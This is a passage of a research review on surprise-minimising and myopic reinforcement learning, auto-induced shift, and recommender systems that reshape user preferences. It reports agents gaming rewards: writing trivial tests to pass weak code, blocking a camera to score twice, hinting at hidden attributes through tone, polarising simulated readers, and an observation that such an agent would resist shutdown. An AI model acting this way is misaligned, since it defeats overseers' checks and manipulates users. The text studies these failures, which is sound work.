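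r = −Σ [ln σ + (s − μ)² / (2σ²)]

The sum runs over the hours. If workers continue to vary as they have in the past, the average of (s − μ)² is σ², so the second term averages one half. The expected reward for each hour is then −ln σ − 0.5. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 units to 1 raises this reward by ln 2, or 0.69, from −1.19 to −0.50. Halving it again adds another 0.69. The formula has no upper limit, so the controller can always increase its reward by making the workers more regular.

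The expected reward does not depend on the mean, so it is the same whether workers use no energy in a given hour or a lot, provided that their use is equally regular. The normal distribution also cannot represent a pattern across days. If a worker always alternates between 2 units one day and 4 the next, a better model could predict every day exactly. The normal distribution captures only a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the controller has an incentive to even out energy use that was already predictable.

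Arnold and colleagues got the best results when they gave the surprise reward a weight of about 0.12. A weight of 0.01 made no meaningful difference, while weights of 0.25 and above did worse than no surprise reward. With the best weight, the controller converged after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the surprise reward, and both versions ended with the same energy reward. Workers' consumption was also more regular throughout training with the surprise reward. Arnold and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the difference in speed may be luck. Since each step represents a day, even the faster controller needed the equivalent of 137 years, which explains why the researchers wanted to refine it in simulation before a planned experiment with real workers.

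Both controllers moved consumption out of the hours when the utility's prices were highest. With the surprise reward, the workers' consumption was tightly concentrated just before the peak. This was cheap for the building, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such spikes would be bad for the grid if many buildings produced them. They explain that the simulated workers shift their energy use when prices are high, so the controller learned to rely on shifting. Its reward did not account for the harm a spike could do to the grid. They therefore describe the controller as exploiting an externality that the simulation left out, and do not consider the result a defect of SMiRL.

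The designers were responsible for the missing cost, and a controller without the surprise reward could exploit it too. But according to the researchers, the controller also made the workers' behaviour so consistent by pushing consumption against the peak, so the surprise reward gave it an additional reason to choose that pattern. The simulated workers follow a fixed rule, so the simulation cannot show how real workers would respond. A real worker's consumption may change because of a deadline or a sick child, and the controller would register that change only as surprise.

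### Partners and other drivers

It can be easier to stop a partner from changing than to learn how the partner changes. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) presents a method explicitly designed to keep a partner's strategy stable. The agent infers its partner's strategy from their last encounter and earns a stability reward when that strategy stays the same. Its total reward is (1 − β) times the task reward plus β times the stability reward.

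In one of Wang and colleagues' seven tasks, a fast car has to overtake a slow one before they reach a hazard in the centre lane. If the fast car moves left early, the slow driver moves right in the next encounter, and the two settle into a convention. Otherwise, the slow driver tries to cut the fast car off by moving into the lane it used last time. Only the agent with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. A SMiRL agent often failed to stabilise its partner. SMiRL rewards familiarity, and Wang and colleagues point out that a partner who switches erratically between a few familiar strategies can still be hard to anticipate.

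Here the predictable outcome was good for both drivers. But the researchers simulated the partners and wrote the rules they followed, and mostly chose tasks in which all the partner's strategies were equally good for the agent. The agent's reward did not include the partner's interests. Wang and colleagues suggest that stabilising a person's strategy could help a robot learn much more efficiently, but leave open how a robot should do so.

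Another approach penalises an agent for behaving unpredictably, so that people and other robots can anticipate it. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) penalise the agent's entropy rate, the average uncertainty about its next state given the states before it. The entropy rate differs from SMiRL's objective. An agent that alternates strictly between two rooms has an entropy rate of zero, but each visit has a surprise of 0.69 under a density that records only how often the agent visits each room.

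On a simulated highway, cars with this penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. At a roundabout, they kept a constant high speed to get through as quickly as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity. Both responses reduce the car's exposure to traffic it cannot predict, whether or not the manoeuvre is safe.

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, tested the link between surprise and caution more directly. They had eight mice cross an arena while a robot chased them and blew air at them, and trained simulated agents in a copy of the arena. The mice waited near the entrance and kept close to the walls, whereas the agents headed straight for the goal. Adding a surprise penalty modelled on SMiRL barely changed the agents' routes and did not teach them to wait. The penalty used a learned model's prediction error as a stand-in for surprise,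 so this was not an exact test of SMiRL.

### Weights, exploration bonuses and observations

The simplest way to limit a surprise reward is to add it to a task reward with a small weight. In *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, Chen (2020) used weights of 0.0001 and 0.000001 in two video games, CoinRun and BossFight. With a simple density model, the surprise reward improved scores on unseen levels of BossFight but made little difference on unseen levels of CoinRun. Agents performed poorly when the surprise reward dominated. Wang and colleagues got the best task results in one of their environments with a much larger weight, β, of between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent did not learn to stabilise its partner at lower values and neglected the task at higher ones.

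The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. Chen's density covered 4,096 pixels, so halving the spread of every pixel would raise the surprise reward by about 2,839 per frame, or 0.28 after multiplying by the weight of 0.0001. With a weight of only 0.12, the energy controller would gain as much reward from halving the spread of consumption in ten hours of the day as from cutting the bill by 56%, if its ordinary reward is minus the natural logarithm of the bill.

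Giving the surprise reward a small weight also leaves the incentive in place. A small weight limits how much task reward the agent will give up for predictability, but when two plans do the task equally well, any positive weight favours the more predictable one. The two energy controllers ended with the same energy reward, but the one with the surprise reward kept the workers more regular. Capping the reward may not help either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found that agents with a capped reward for meeting simulated needs mostly failed their task when they could press a button to reset those needs, until each press was penalised.

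An exploration bonus can get an agent out of a dark room, but it doesn't necessarily protect the surroundings. Adding one to SMiRL improved the humanoid's gait on the treadmill, made no difference on the cliff or pedestal, and helped the HauntedHouse agent find the safe room. Where the bonus helped, the agent used what it had discovered to reduce its surprise further. Hugessen and colleagues instead reward an agent for controlling its environment, whether that raises or lowers surprise. In each episode, the agent chooses to minimise or maximise surprise based on which changes the entropy more, compared with acting at random. Their agent found the exit of the maze and caught more than half the butterflies on a large map. On a small map, where catching and avoiding butterflies changed the entropy about equally, it settled on avoiding them.

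In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) propose a single reward equal to the expected information gain minus a weight, λ, times the randomness that learning cannot remove. Suppose an agent faces two switches. The first always gives the same one of two results, but the agent does not yet know which. The agent knows that the second gives either result at random, with even odds. With λ at 0.5, the first switch is worth 0.69 and the second −0.35. After one press, the agent has nothing more to learn from the first switch, so its value drops to 0, but the agent still prefers it to the random one.

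This gives the agent no reason to seek the dark room while there is something to learn. It also improves on SMiRL by stopping the agent from simplifying the world just because it doesn't yet understand it. But once the agent understands a region, only the penalty for randomness is left, so it goes back to minimising surprise, as Furutanpey and Dustdar intend. An agent that had learned all it could about a person would favour whatever made that person less random.

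Designers can also restrict what the agent observes, since it has no direct incentive to steady anything that its density leaves out. Berseth and colleagues suggest that designers could specify tasks this way instead of writing rewards. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) applies a similar idea to Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The agent sees the bird and the pipes but minimises surprise only about a signal that is 1 while the bird is still in the game and 0 otherwise, so the changing scenery does not add to the surprise it minimises. Untrained agents survived for about 19 to 62 steps, long enough to make the value 1 familiar. In an experiment with ten seeds, the agent then learned to keep the bird flying.

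An energy controller could likewise observe only the building's total consumption, so one worker's busy day could offset another's quiet one. Whether limiting what an agent observes leaves people freer depends on what it still observes. An agent that minimises surprise about whether it is still running has no direct reason to make people's routines more regular, but it does have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

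## A simulated news recommender that changes its audience

A SMiRL agent is designed to make its surroundings predictable and is rewarded for doing so. A news recommender is usually trained only to predict the next click, with no reward for making its audience more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues used two very small tests and a simulated news site to study whether such a system could still learn to change its audience, and which training methods would lead it to do so. The idea first appeared in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

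### Shifts and incentives

Auto-induced shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. On a news site, different people may start to visit (covariate shift), or the same people may start to click on different things (concept shift). Data can also shift for outside reasons, as when the first snow changes the data for a crash predictor trained on summer roads.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models populations that respond to a deployed predictor while also drifting for outside reasons. Live data usually mixes both kinds of change, and they are hard to separate in a real site's logs. In a simulation, the programmer knows the cause of every change.

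Whenever some types of reader are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive away the unpredictable ones. The training method determines whether this incentive is hidden from the learner or revealed to it. If it is revealed, a capable learner would learn to drive those readers away.

Engineers already hide incentives from models on purpose. For example, they keep test data out of training because a model would get a better test score by memorising the answers. Krueger and colleagues conclude that choosing an algorithm is part of specifying a task. The metric specifies the goal, and the algorithm helps determine which ways of reaching it the learner will find.

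### A forecast that pays off one step later

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting 0 for each minimises the expected loss at that step. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5, and otherwise has a variance of σ².

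A prediction of *p* for the second number has an expected squared error of 1 + *p*². Moving *p* from 0 to just over 0.5 therefore costs 0.25 now and saves σ² at the next step. If σ² is 1, the two policies compare like this:

| Prediction for the second number | Expected error on it now | Expected error on the first number at the next step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
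| Just over 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

A learner fails the test if it predicts more than 0.5, because it is then sacrificing accuracy on one number to make another easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent does not favour this behaviour. After each step, it moves the prediction towards the number that has just appeared, and those numbers average zero. The bad prediction reduces the error for the other number one step later, but gradient descent does not trace that reduction back to the prediction that caused it.

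### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

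The designers want a myopic agent, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperation counts as failure because it means giving up reward now to improve later circumstances, as a recommender would if it accepted some bad predictions to get an audience that is easier to predict. The agent cannot observe its previous move, and its policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, adjusts that number and gives no weight to later rewards.

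### Selection among myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that engineers use to tune learning systems while they train. It works as follows:

1. Many learners train in parallel for an interval of T steps, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. The program ranks them by performance.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. A copy includes everything the learner has learned as well as its settings, such as its learning rate.
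4. It changes all the learners' settings slightly at random, and the next interval begins.

In both tests, the program ranked learners only by their result at the last step of the interval, but that result depends on the state that the learner's previous action produced. After ten steps, a steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector scores −0.5, so the program copies the cooperator. Each learner's own short-sighted updates still push it towards defection, but selection can outweigh them.

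Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that do no learning of their own, with selection after every step. All five are cooperating when learner 1 switches to defection. A copied learner takes over the environment of the learner it replaces, including the consequences of that learner's last move. Following the rules from there gives these moves and rewards:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 |
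| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 |

Defection spreads once, because the first defector profits from its earlier cooperation. The defectors then face the consequences of their own past moves, and selection removes them. Cooperation cannot always spread from a single learner this way. A lone cooperator among defectors scores −1 on its first cooperative step, so selection after that step would remove it. If it cooperates twice before the next selection, it scores 0 and outscores all the others.

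### What happened in the two tests

With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training, large populations often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations are more likely to contain, by chance, a learner that influences its future, and selection then copies that learner. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection also raised the failure rate, since they give selection more chances to act.

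Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations and ran a control experiment for each. One is that the outer layer of training optimises over a longer period than the learners do. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer that used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of rewards over the last T steps. Agents then learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts. But it cannot be the full explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1.

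The other explanation is that cooperation tends to coincide with good circumstances, because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. The researchers tested this with Q-learning, which needs no outer layer. Their version kept an average of the reward that had followed each action and put no weight on the future. It usually chose the action with the higher average, with an exploration rate of 10%.

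If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent tends to repeat itself. During a run of cooperation, most cooperative moves earn 0. An exploratory defection earns 0.5, which can raise the average for defection enough to make the agent switch. Further defections earn −0.5 each, which lowers the average for defection, and the agent returns to cooperating.

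In three of the five runs that the paper first presents, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In the full set, 10 of 30 runs failed, and the cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But they had to start each agent with one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5, and with its previous move set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The result therefore shows that setting the weight on the future to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary Q-learner would fail.

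In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learners that, like this one, estimate the value of each action, in settings where rewards depend on the learner's general policy as well as the action it takes. They prove that if such a learner stops exploring, settles on a policy and has accurate estimates, every action it takes must be the best available given that policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns 0.5 more under any fixed policy, so the learner could settle only on constant defection. Krueger and colleagues' agents never stopped exploring, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the same reasoning explains their estimates. In the runs that failed, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07 and the agent kept switching. In the runs that passed, the estimates separated to about −0.45 for defection and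 −0.92 for cooperation.

### The news site

The simulated site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a loyalty, which determines how often it visits, and an interest in each type of article. At every step:

1. The program draws a visitor, with loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, which knows the visitor's type, chooses the top article at random according to its predicted click probabilities.
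3. The visitor clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. The type's interest in the top article rises by 0.003, and the program rescales its interests so that they keep the same overall size.

For example, if a visitor's interest in the top article is 0.5, loyalty rises by 0.015, and the odds that the next visitor is of the same type rise by about 1.5%. The loyalty rule represents people's tendency to seek out what they already like. The interest rule draws on experiments in which a single exposure to a false news story made people more likely to believe it. The simulation applies this effect to every article and every reader, and Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

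The recommender is a small neural network that learns from each click to predict which article a reader will choose. Its own training does not reward it for changing readers. The researchers ran 20 recommenders side by side, each with its own copy of the same initial readers. In one condition, the recommenders only learned from clicks. In the other, the researchers also ranked them by accuracy every ten steps and replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. They ran 20 trials of each condition, using the same random seeds for both.

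Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, nearly all visits typically came from a single type of reader.

The researchers built this influence into the site, so the experiment is not evidence that recommenders change people. On this site, every article shown raises interest in its topic, regardless of who chose it or why, and audiences shifted under ordinary training too. The experiment measured how much extra shift came from adding selection while the readers, the network and the accuracy measure stayed the same.

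A more accurate recommender would be expected to cause some extra shift, because it shows people more of what they like and so raises their loyalty faster. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared shift at equal levels of accuracy. They measured the change in interests by the angle between a type's old and new interests, and the change in audience by the divergence between the old and new mix of readers. Recommenders under selection caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that selection reveals. This comparison pools learners from all trials and all stages of training, so it is weaker evidence than the two small tests, where the only way to get a better long-run score is the one under study.

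The 60% figure also does not follow from the printed equations, which rescale each type's interests to a length of 1 before converting them into click probabilities. This caps the chance of a click on any one article at about 24%, so no recommender could predict clicks with 60% accuracy. The simulation presumably used a different scale, so the 60% figure can't be assumed to hold for real sites.

The overall pattern held under other settings, as long as the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suggest that when interests change quickly, a recommender has to relearn its predictions, which leaves less for selection to act on. Their results therefore do not extend to a site that changes its readers' interests faster than it gains and loses readers.

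### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. With 100 learners and selection every ten steps, a learner visits ten copies before selection and never returns to one it has influenced.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating learner still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because selection depends on relative performance, cooperating helps a competitor. Swapping brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also prevented the Q-learning failures in every run, because a learner's current action was no longer evidence of the previous action in its new environment. Swapping was less effective in small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step,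 agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the news site, swapping made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift under selection, and without selection it mainly hampered learning. The researchers attribute this to the 20 audiences diverging, so that a recommendation that suits one audience may be wrong for the next. In the two tests, by contrast, every copy of the environment follows the same simple rule, and the best immediate action is the same in all of them.

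The method also assumes that the copies do not influence each other. A company could divide its users among several recommenders, but users in different groups talk to each other and read the same news. If a recommender changed what one group talked about, it could change what the other groups clicked on.

### Retraining without selection

Most companies retrain a model on recent data and deploy it again, whether or not they run a population of learners. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that this loop can settle down even when the model has a strong influence on its own data. He assumes that an outcome, such as how long people watch a video, is partly a stable signal *f*\*, such as the video's quality, and partly a response to the current prediction *f*. Retraining then produces this new prediction:

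new *f* = (α*f*\* + β*f*) / (1 + δ)

Here α is the strength of the signal, β is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty the engineer sets on large predictions. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and there is no penalty. If a video's quality is worth 10 minutes and the site predicts 20, people watch for 19 minutes on average. The next model predicts 19, people watch for 18.1, and the predictions keep falling towards 10. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the original error remains.

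If β is greater than 1, the predictions diverge unless the penalty is large enough. With β at 2 and δ at 4, their distance from the resting point shrinks by 60% each round. The resting point is then a fraction of the stable signal, so the model ranks the videos correctly but gets the absolute watch times wrong.

This is reassuring about a model that keeps adjusting to its own influence, but it does not solve the news site's problem. In Hardt's model, the stable signal does not depend on what the site displays, whereas everything the simulated news site displays permanently changes a reader's interests. His theorem also holds however the mix of visitors changes, as long as no type disappears completely, because the best prediction for each type stays the same. A site could therefore end up with correct predictions for ten types of reader while almost all its visitors belonged to one.

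### Later tests of myopic training

Krueger later suggested giving the prisoner's dilemma to language models, in *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, which reports no results. The test evaluates a learning algorithm, so researchers would need a way to give a finished model the goal. If they state it in a prompt, the result may depend on the wording. They could instead fine-tune the model on the test with myopic rewards. Krueger would regard cooperation after such fine-tuning as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous, although it might also come from imitating far-sighted people in the training text. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the paper is probably in its training data.

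In ordinary text prediction, the corresponding failure would be to predict the next word less well in order to predict later words better. *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* defines non-myopia this way. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that training encourages this behaviour, even though the objective appears to concern only the next word.

The most direct later test of myopic training is Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to maximise only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer bases this approval on how useful an action is likely to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn far-sighted plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an agent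 under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. The myopic agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy test cases and then wrote poor code that passed them. Across ten random seeds per method, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setup resembles the prisoner's dilemma, since easy test cases benefit the model only at the next step, when it writes the code.

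A developer who chose between the two agents by measured reward would keep the one that wrote easy tests, which would undo the protection. A related problem is that approval based on outcomes gives a myopic agent a reason to influence those outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues found this in a simulated loan task, where the agent had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality. When they based approval on the decision a frozen model made from the summary, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

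MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. It may also reduce performance, because the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer does not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for present systems.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to another of the experiments, in which an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. In the original data, the agent under ordinary reinforcement learning did this in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent never did. Heath checked these figures against the released data, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to judge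 actions from examples. His best agent of this kind never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Most configurations were run only once, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to be able to cheat.

Heath lists content recommendation among the settings that researchers should try next. A short horizon suits this setting because a recommender takes many steps to change preferences. The hard part would be finding an approval signal that reflects what is valuable to users, since the recommender might be distorting measures such as clicks and watch time.

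## Recommender systems, user preferences and penalties for changing them

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already reshape their audiences, as the simulated news recommender did. Platforms train these algorithms to get clicks, and one might expect them to learn what each person likes. Russell says the real solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". His argument has five steps:

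1. A platform rewards its algorithm for clicks.
2. What the algorithm displays can change what a person wants.
3. Some people's clicks are easier to predict than others'. Russell's example is people with extreme political views.
4. An algorithm gets more clicks from a predictable person, because it knows what to offer.
5. An algorithm that learns from its results will therefore learn to make people more predictable, even if nobody intended this.

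Russell attributes very large consequences to this process, including the resurgence of fascism. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubts that present systems do. People are hard to change, so the gain from changing them may be tiny compared with the noise in the data and the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. If a site introduces someone to a new video channel, their later clicks may be easier to predict because they now know about the channel, even though their tastes are the same.

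### Accuracy, clicks and engagement

Russell's argument starts with clicks and ends with predictability, but a system that maximises one does not necessarily maximise the other. Suppose a system shows a person one video every evening and knows the exact chance of a click:

| Chance of a click | Log loss of a perfect predictor | Clicks per 100 videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.098 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 50 |
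| 95% | 0.199 | 95 |

A system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks does best with the person who almost never clicks, so it could improve its score by boring people. If it were scored on clicks instead, it would do best with the person who clicks 95% of the time, and better with the least predictable person than with the one who almost never clicks.

*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) analyses a platform that cares only about accuracy. In its fictitious example, the platform wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use an app at the wheel. It makes predictions for a sample of drivers, spends a week adjusting their notifications to bring their behaviour closer to the predictions, and then shows the insurer how accurate it was. Suppose it predicts 30 minutes for a driver who would have used the app for 20. The squared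 error would have been 100, but if notifications raise the driver's use to 28 minutes, it falls to 4. The driver is now at greater risk, and the insurer has paid for accuracy that may not hold for drivers whose notifications the platform doesn't adjust. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that any platform does this.

A recommender system that maximises clicks benefits from more predictable users only when it loses clicks because it is uncertain what they want. Suppose someone wants politics on half of all evenings and sport on the rest, and clicks only on a video that matches. A system that shows one video an evening and can't tell which the person wants gets about 50 clicks in 100 evenings. It would get 100 if the person came to want politics every evening, but it would also get 100 by showing both videos side by side. Changing the person increases clicks only on later evenings,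 so a learner that maximises immediate clicks isn't rewarded for it, unless learners are selected for their clicks over a longer period.

A recommender trained for long-run engagement can learn to change a user's preferences when this increases later engagement. The increase has to exceed any engagement lost while bringing the change about, and the user has to keep coming back. Someone who sees only politics may get bored and leave. The change that increases engagement most may also not make the user more predictable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and that strong preferences can produce more engagement than mild ones.

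Engagement is the objective that matters most commercially. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, and calls aggregate engagement the platform's central business metric. Russell's claim therefore needs the most additional assumptions when the objective is engagement, which is the one large platforms pursue.

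### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender that maximises long-term clicks would change its users' opinions to get more of them, which they call user tampering. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each simulated reader, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing reader initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan reader more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

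Showing the left-wing reader a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers the expected clicks on that recommendation by 0.3. If 20 recommendations remain, this still increases total expected clicks as long as it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The researchers trained the recommender with a version of Q-learning that counted later clicks, and it learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed readers centrist and left-wing articles to identify their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles to left-wing readers, who rarely clicked on them. In the second half, when these readers had become more left-wing, it recommended left-wing articles to them. It treated right-wing readers the same way, with the sides swapped, and gave centrists, whom it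 could not polarise, what they already liked. It used the same strategy on types of reader that were not in its training.

The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a strategy that polarises readers when one exists. However, a crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on the manipulative strategy even though a similar reward was available without it. The similar rewards also suggest that a designer could rule out deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward, at least in this simulation.

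The recommender also did not aim at predictability. It gains clicks whenever the left-wing reader becomes more likely to click on a left-wing article, even when this makes the reader harder to predict. As the chance of a click rises from 40% to 50%, the log loss of a perfect predictor rises from 0.673 to 0.693, and it then falls to 0.562 if the chance reaches the 75% limit.

### Simulated users whose predictability pays

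Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that making people predictable would raise engagement. Each user's preference and each item of content is represented as a direction on a circle. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to how common it is in the list they see, multiplied by *e* to the power of β times the engagement. A larger β makes the choice less random.

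The researchers made β depend on the user's preference, with a peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. Suppose half the items in a list match the user's preference perfectly and the other half are its opposite. A user with a β of 1 picks a match 88% of the time, for an average engagement of 0.76. A user with a β of 4 almost always picks a match, for an average of nearly 1. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users towards 270°.

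The simulated users' preferences started at around 130°. Users expected future lists to resemble the most common items in the current one, and their preferences drifted towards ones that would make those future lists more satisfying. A far-sighted recommender moved users a long way from their initial preferences and concentrated them in one region. A myopic one moved them in the same direction, but less. When the lists were random, most users drifted towards the opposite peak, at 80°.

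This is close to the process Russell describes, but the researchers say that they set up the experiment so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may not have this property. The simulation shows concretely how the process could work and can be used to test remedies, but it can't establish that real people become less random as their preferences change.

### How far a platform can move its users

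A platform gains little from steering if it can't move people far. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far it can:

P = the maximum, over the changes *f* the platform could make, of the average over users *u* of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a user's data under the present system, z_f(u) is what the data would be after change *f*, and dist is whatever distance an investigator cares about, such as the change in weekly hours of political video. One available change might add three hours for 20 in every 100 users and nothing for the rest, an average of 0.6 hours per user. If the only other available change would add half an hour for everyone, its average is 0.5, so the platform's performative power is the larger average, 0.6.

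The paper proves that performative power limits what a platform can gain by steering. If the platform simply trains the best model for its existing data, its loss after deployment will be at most 4LP higher than the lowest loss it could achieve by steering, where P is its performative power and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If L is 0.1 per hour in this example, and the loss depends only on those hours, steering can reduce the loss by at most 0.24. A platform with little performative power therefore has little reason to steer. A platform with high performative power may also have little reason to, because it might be able to move people a long way without making them any easier to predict.

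Hardt and colleagues also study a simplified market in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a firm. A firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and less when people have good alternatives. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium. This result assumes people switch to whichever firm treats them better, but switching is harder when their friends are all on one platform.

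The definition lets investigators measure power without knowing a platform's goals or how its algorithm works. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that investigators can use it to ask what a platform could do or to quantify the effect of something it has done. The effect of display position gives a lower bound. For example, if swapping the top two items changes the proportion of viewers who choose the former top item by 20 percentage points, performative power over what people consume is at least 0.2, provided that what one viewer sees does not affect the others. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured the power of search engines with a browser extension that ran randomised experiments on the arrangement of results. Such experiments measure influence over clicks, which can be large even when people's preferences stay the same.

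### Experiments on real feeds

To find out whether recommendations change preferences, researchers must separate the effect of a recommendation from the taste that prompted it. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) explains that this is hard to do with ordinary usage data. Controlled experiments can separate the two, but they require access to a platform's users and algorithm. People in different experimental groups may also influence each other, which biases the comparison.

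Platforms have the access they need to run experiments on their users. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix displayed one category, such as television series or unscripted shows, more often and others less often. This design isolates the immediate effect of prominence on viewing. To detect a change in taste, researchers would also have to follow viewers after the extra prominence ended.

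Some experiments have measured political attitudes directly, with mixed results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged, and some of their opinions moved in a conservative direction, for example on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. One explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found no significant change in political attitudes when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Their participants were already used to the algorithm,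 so this result is consistent with the small effect of switching it off on X.

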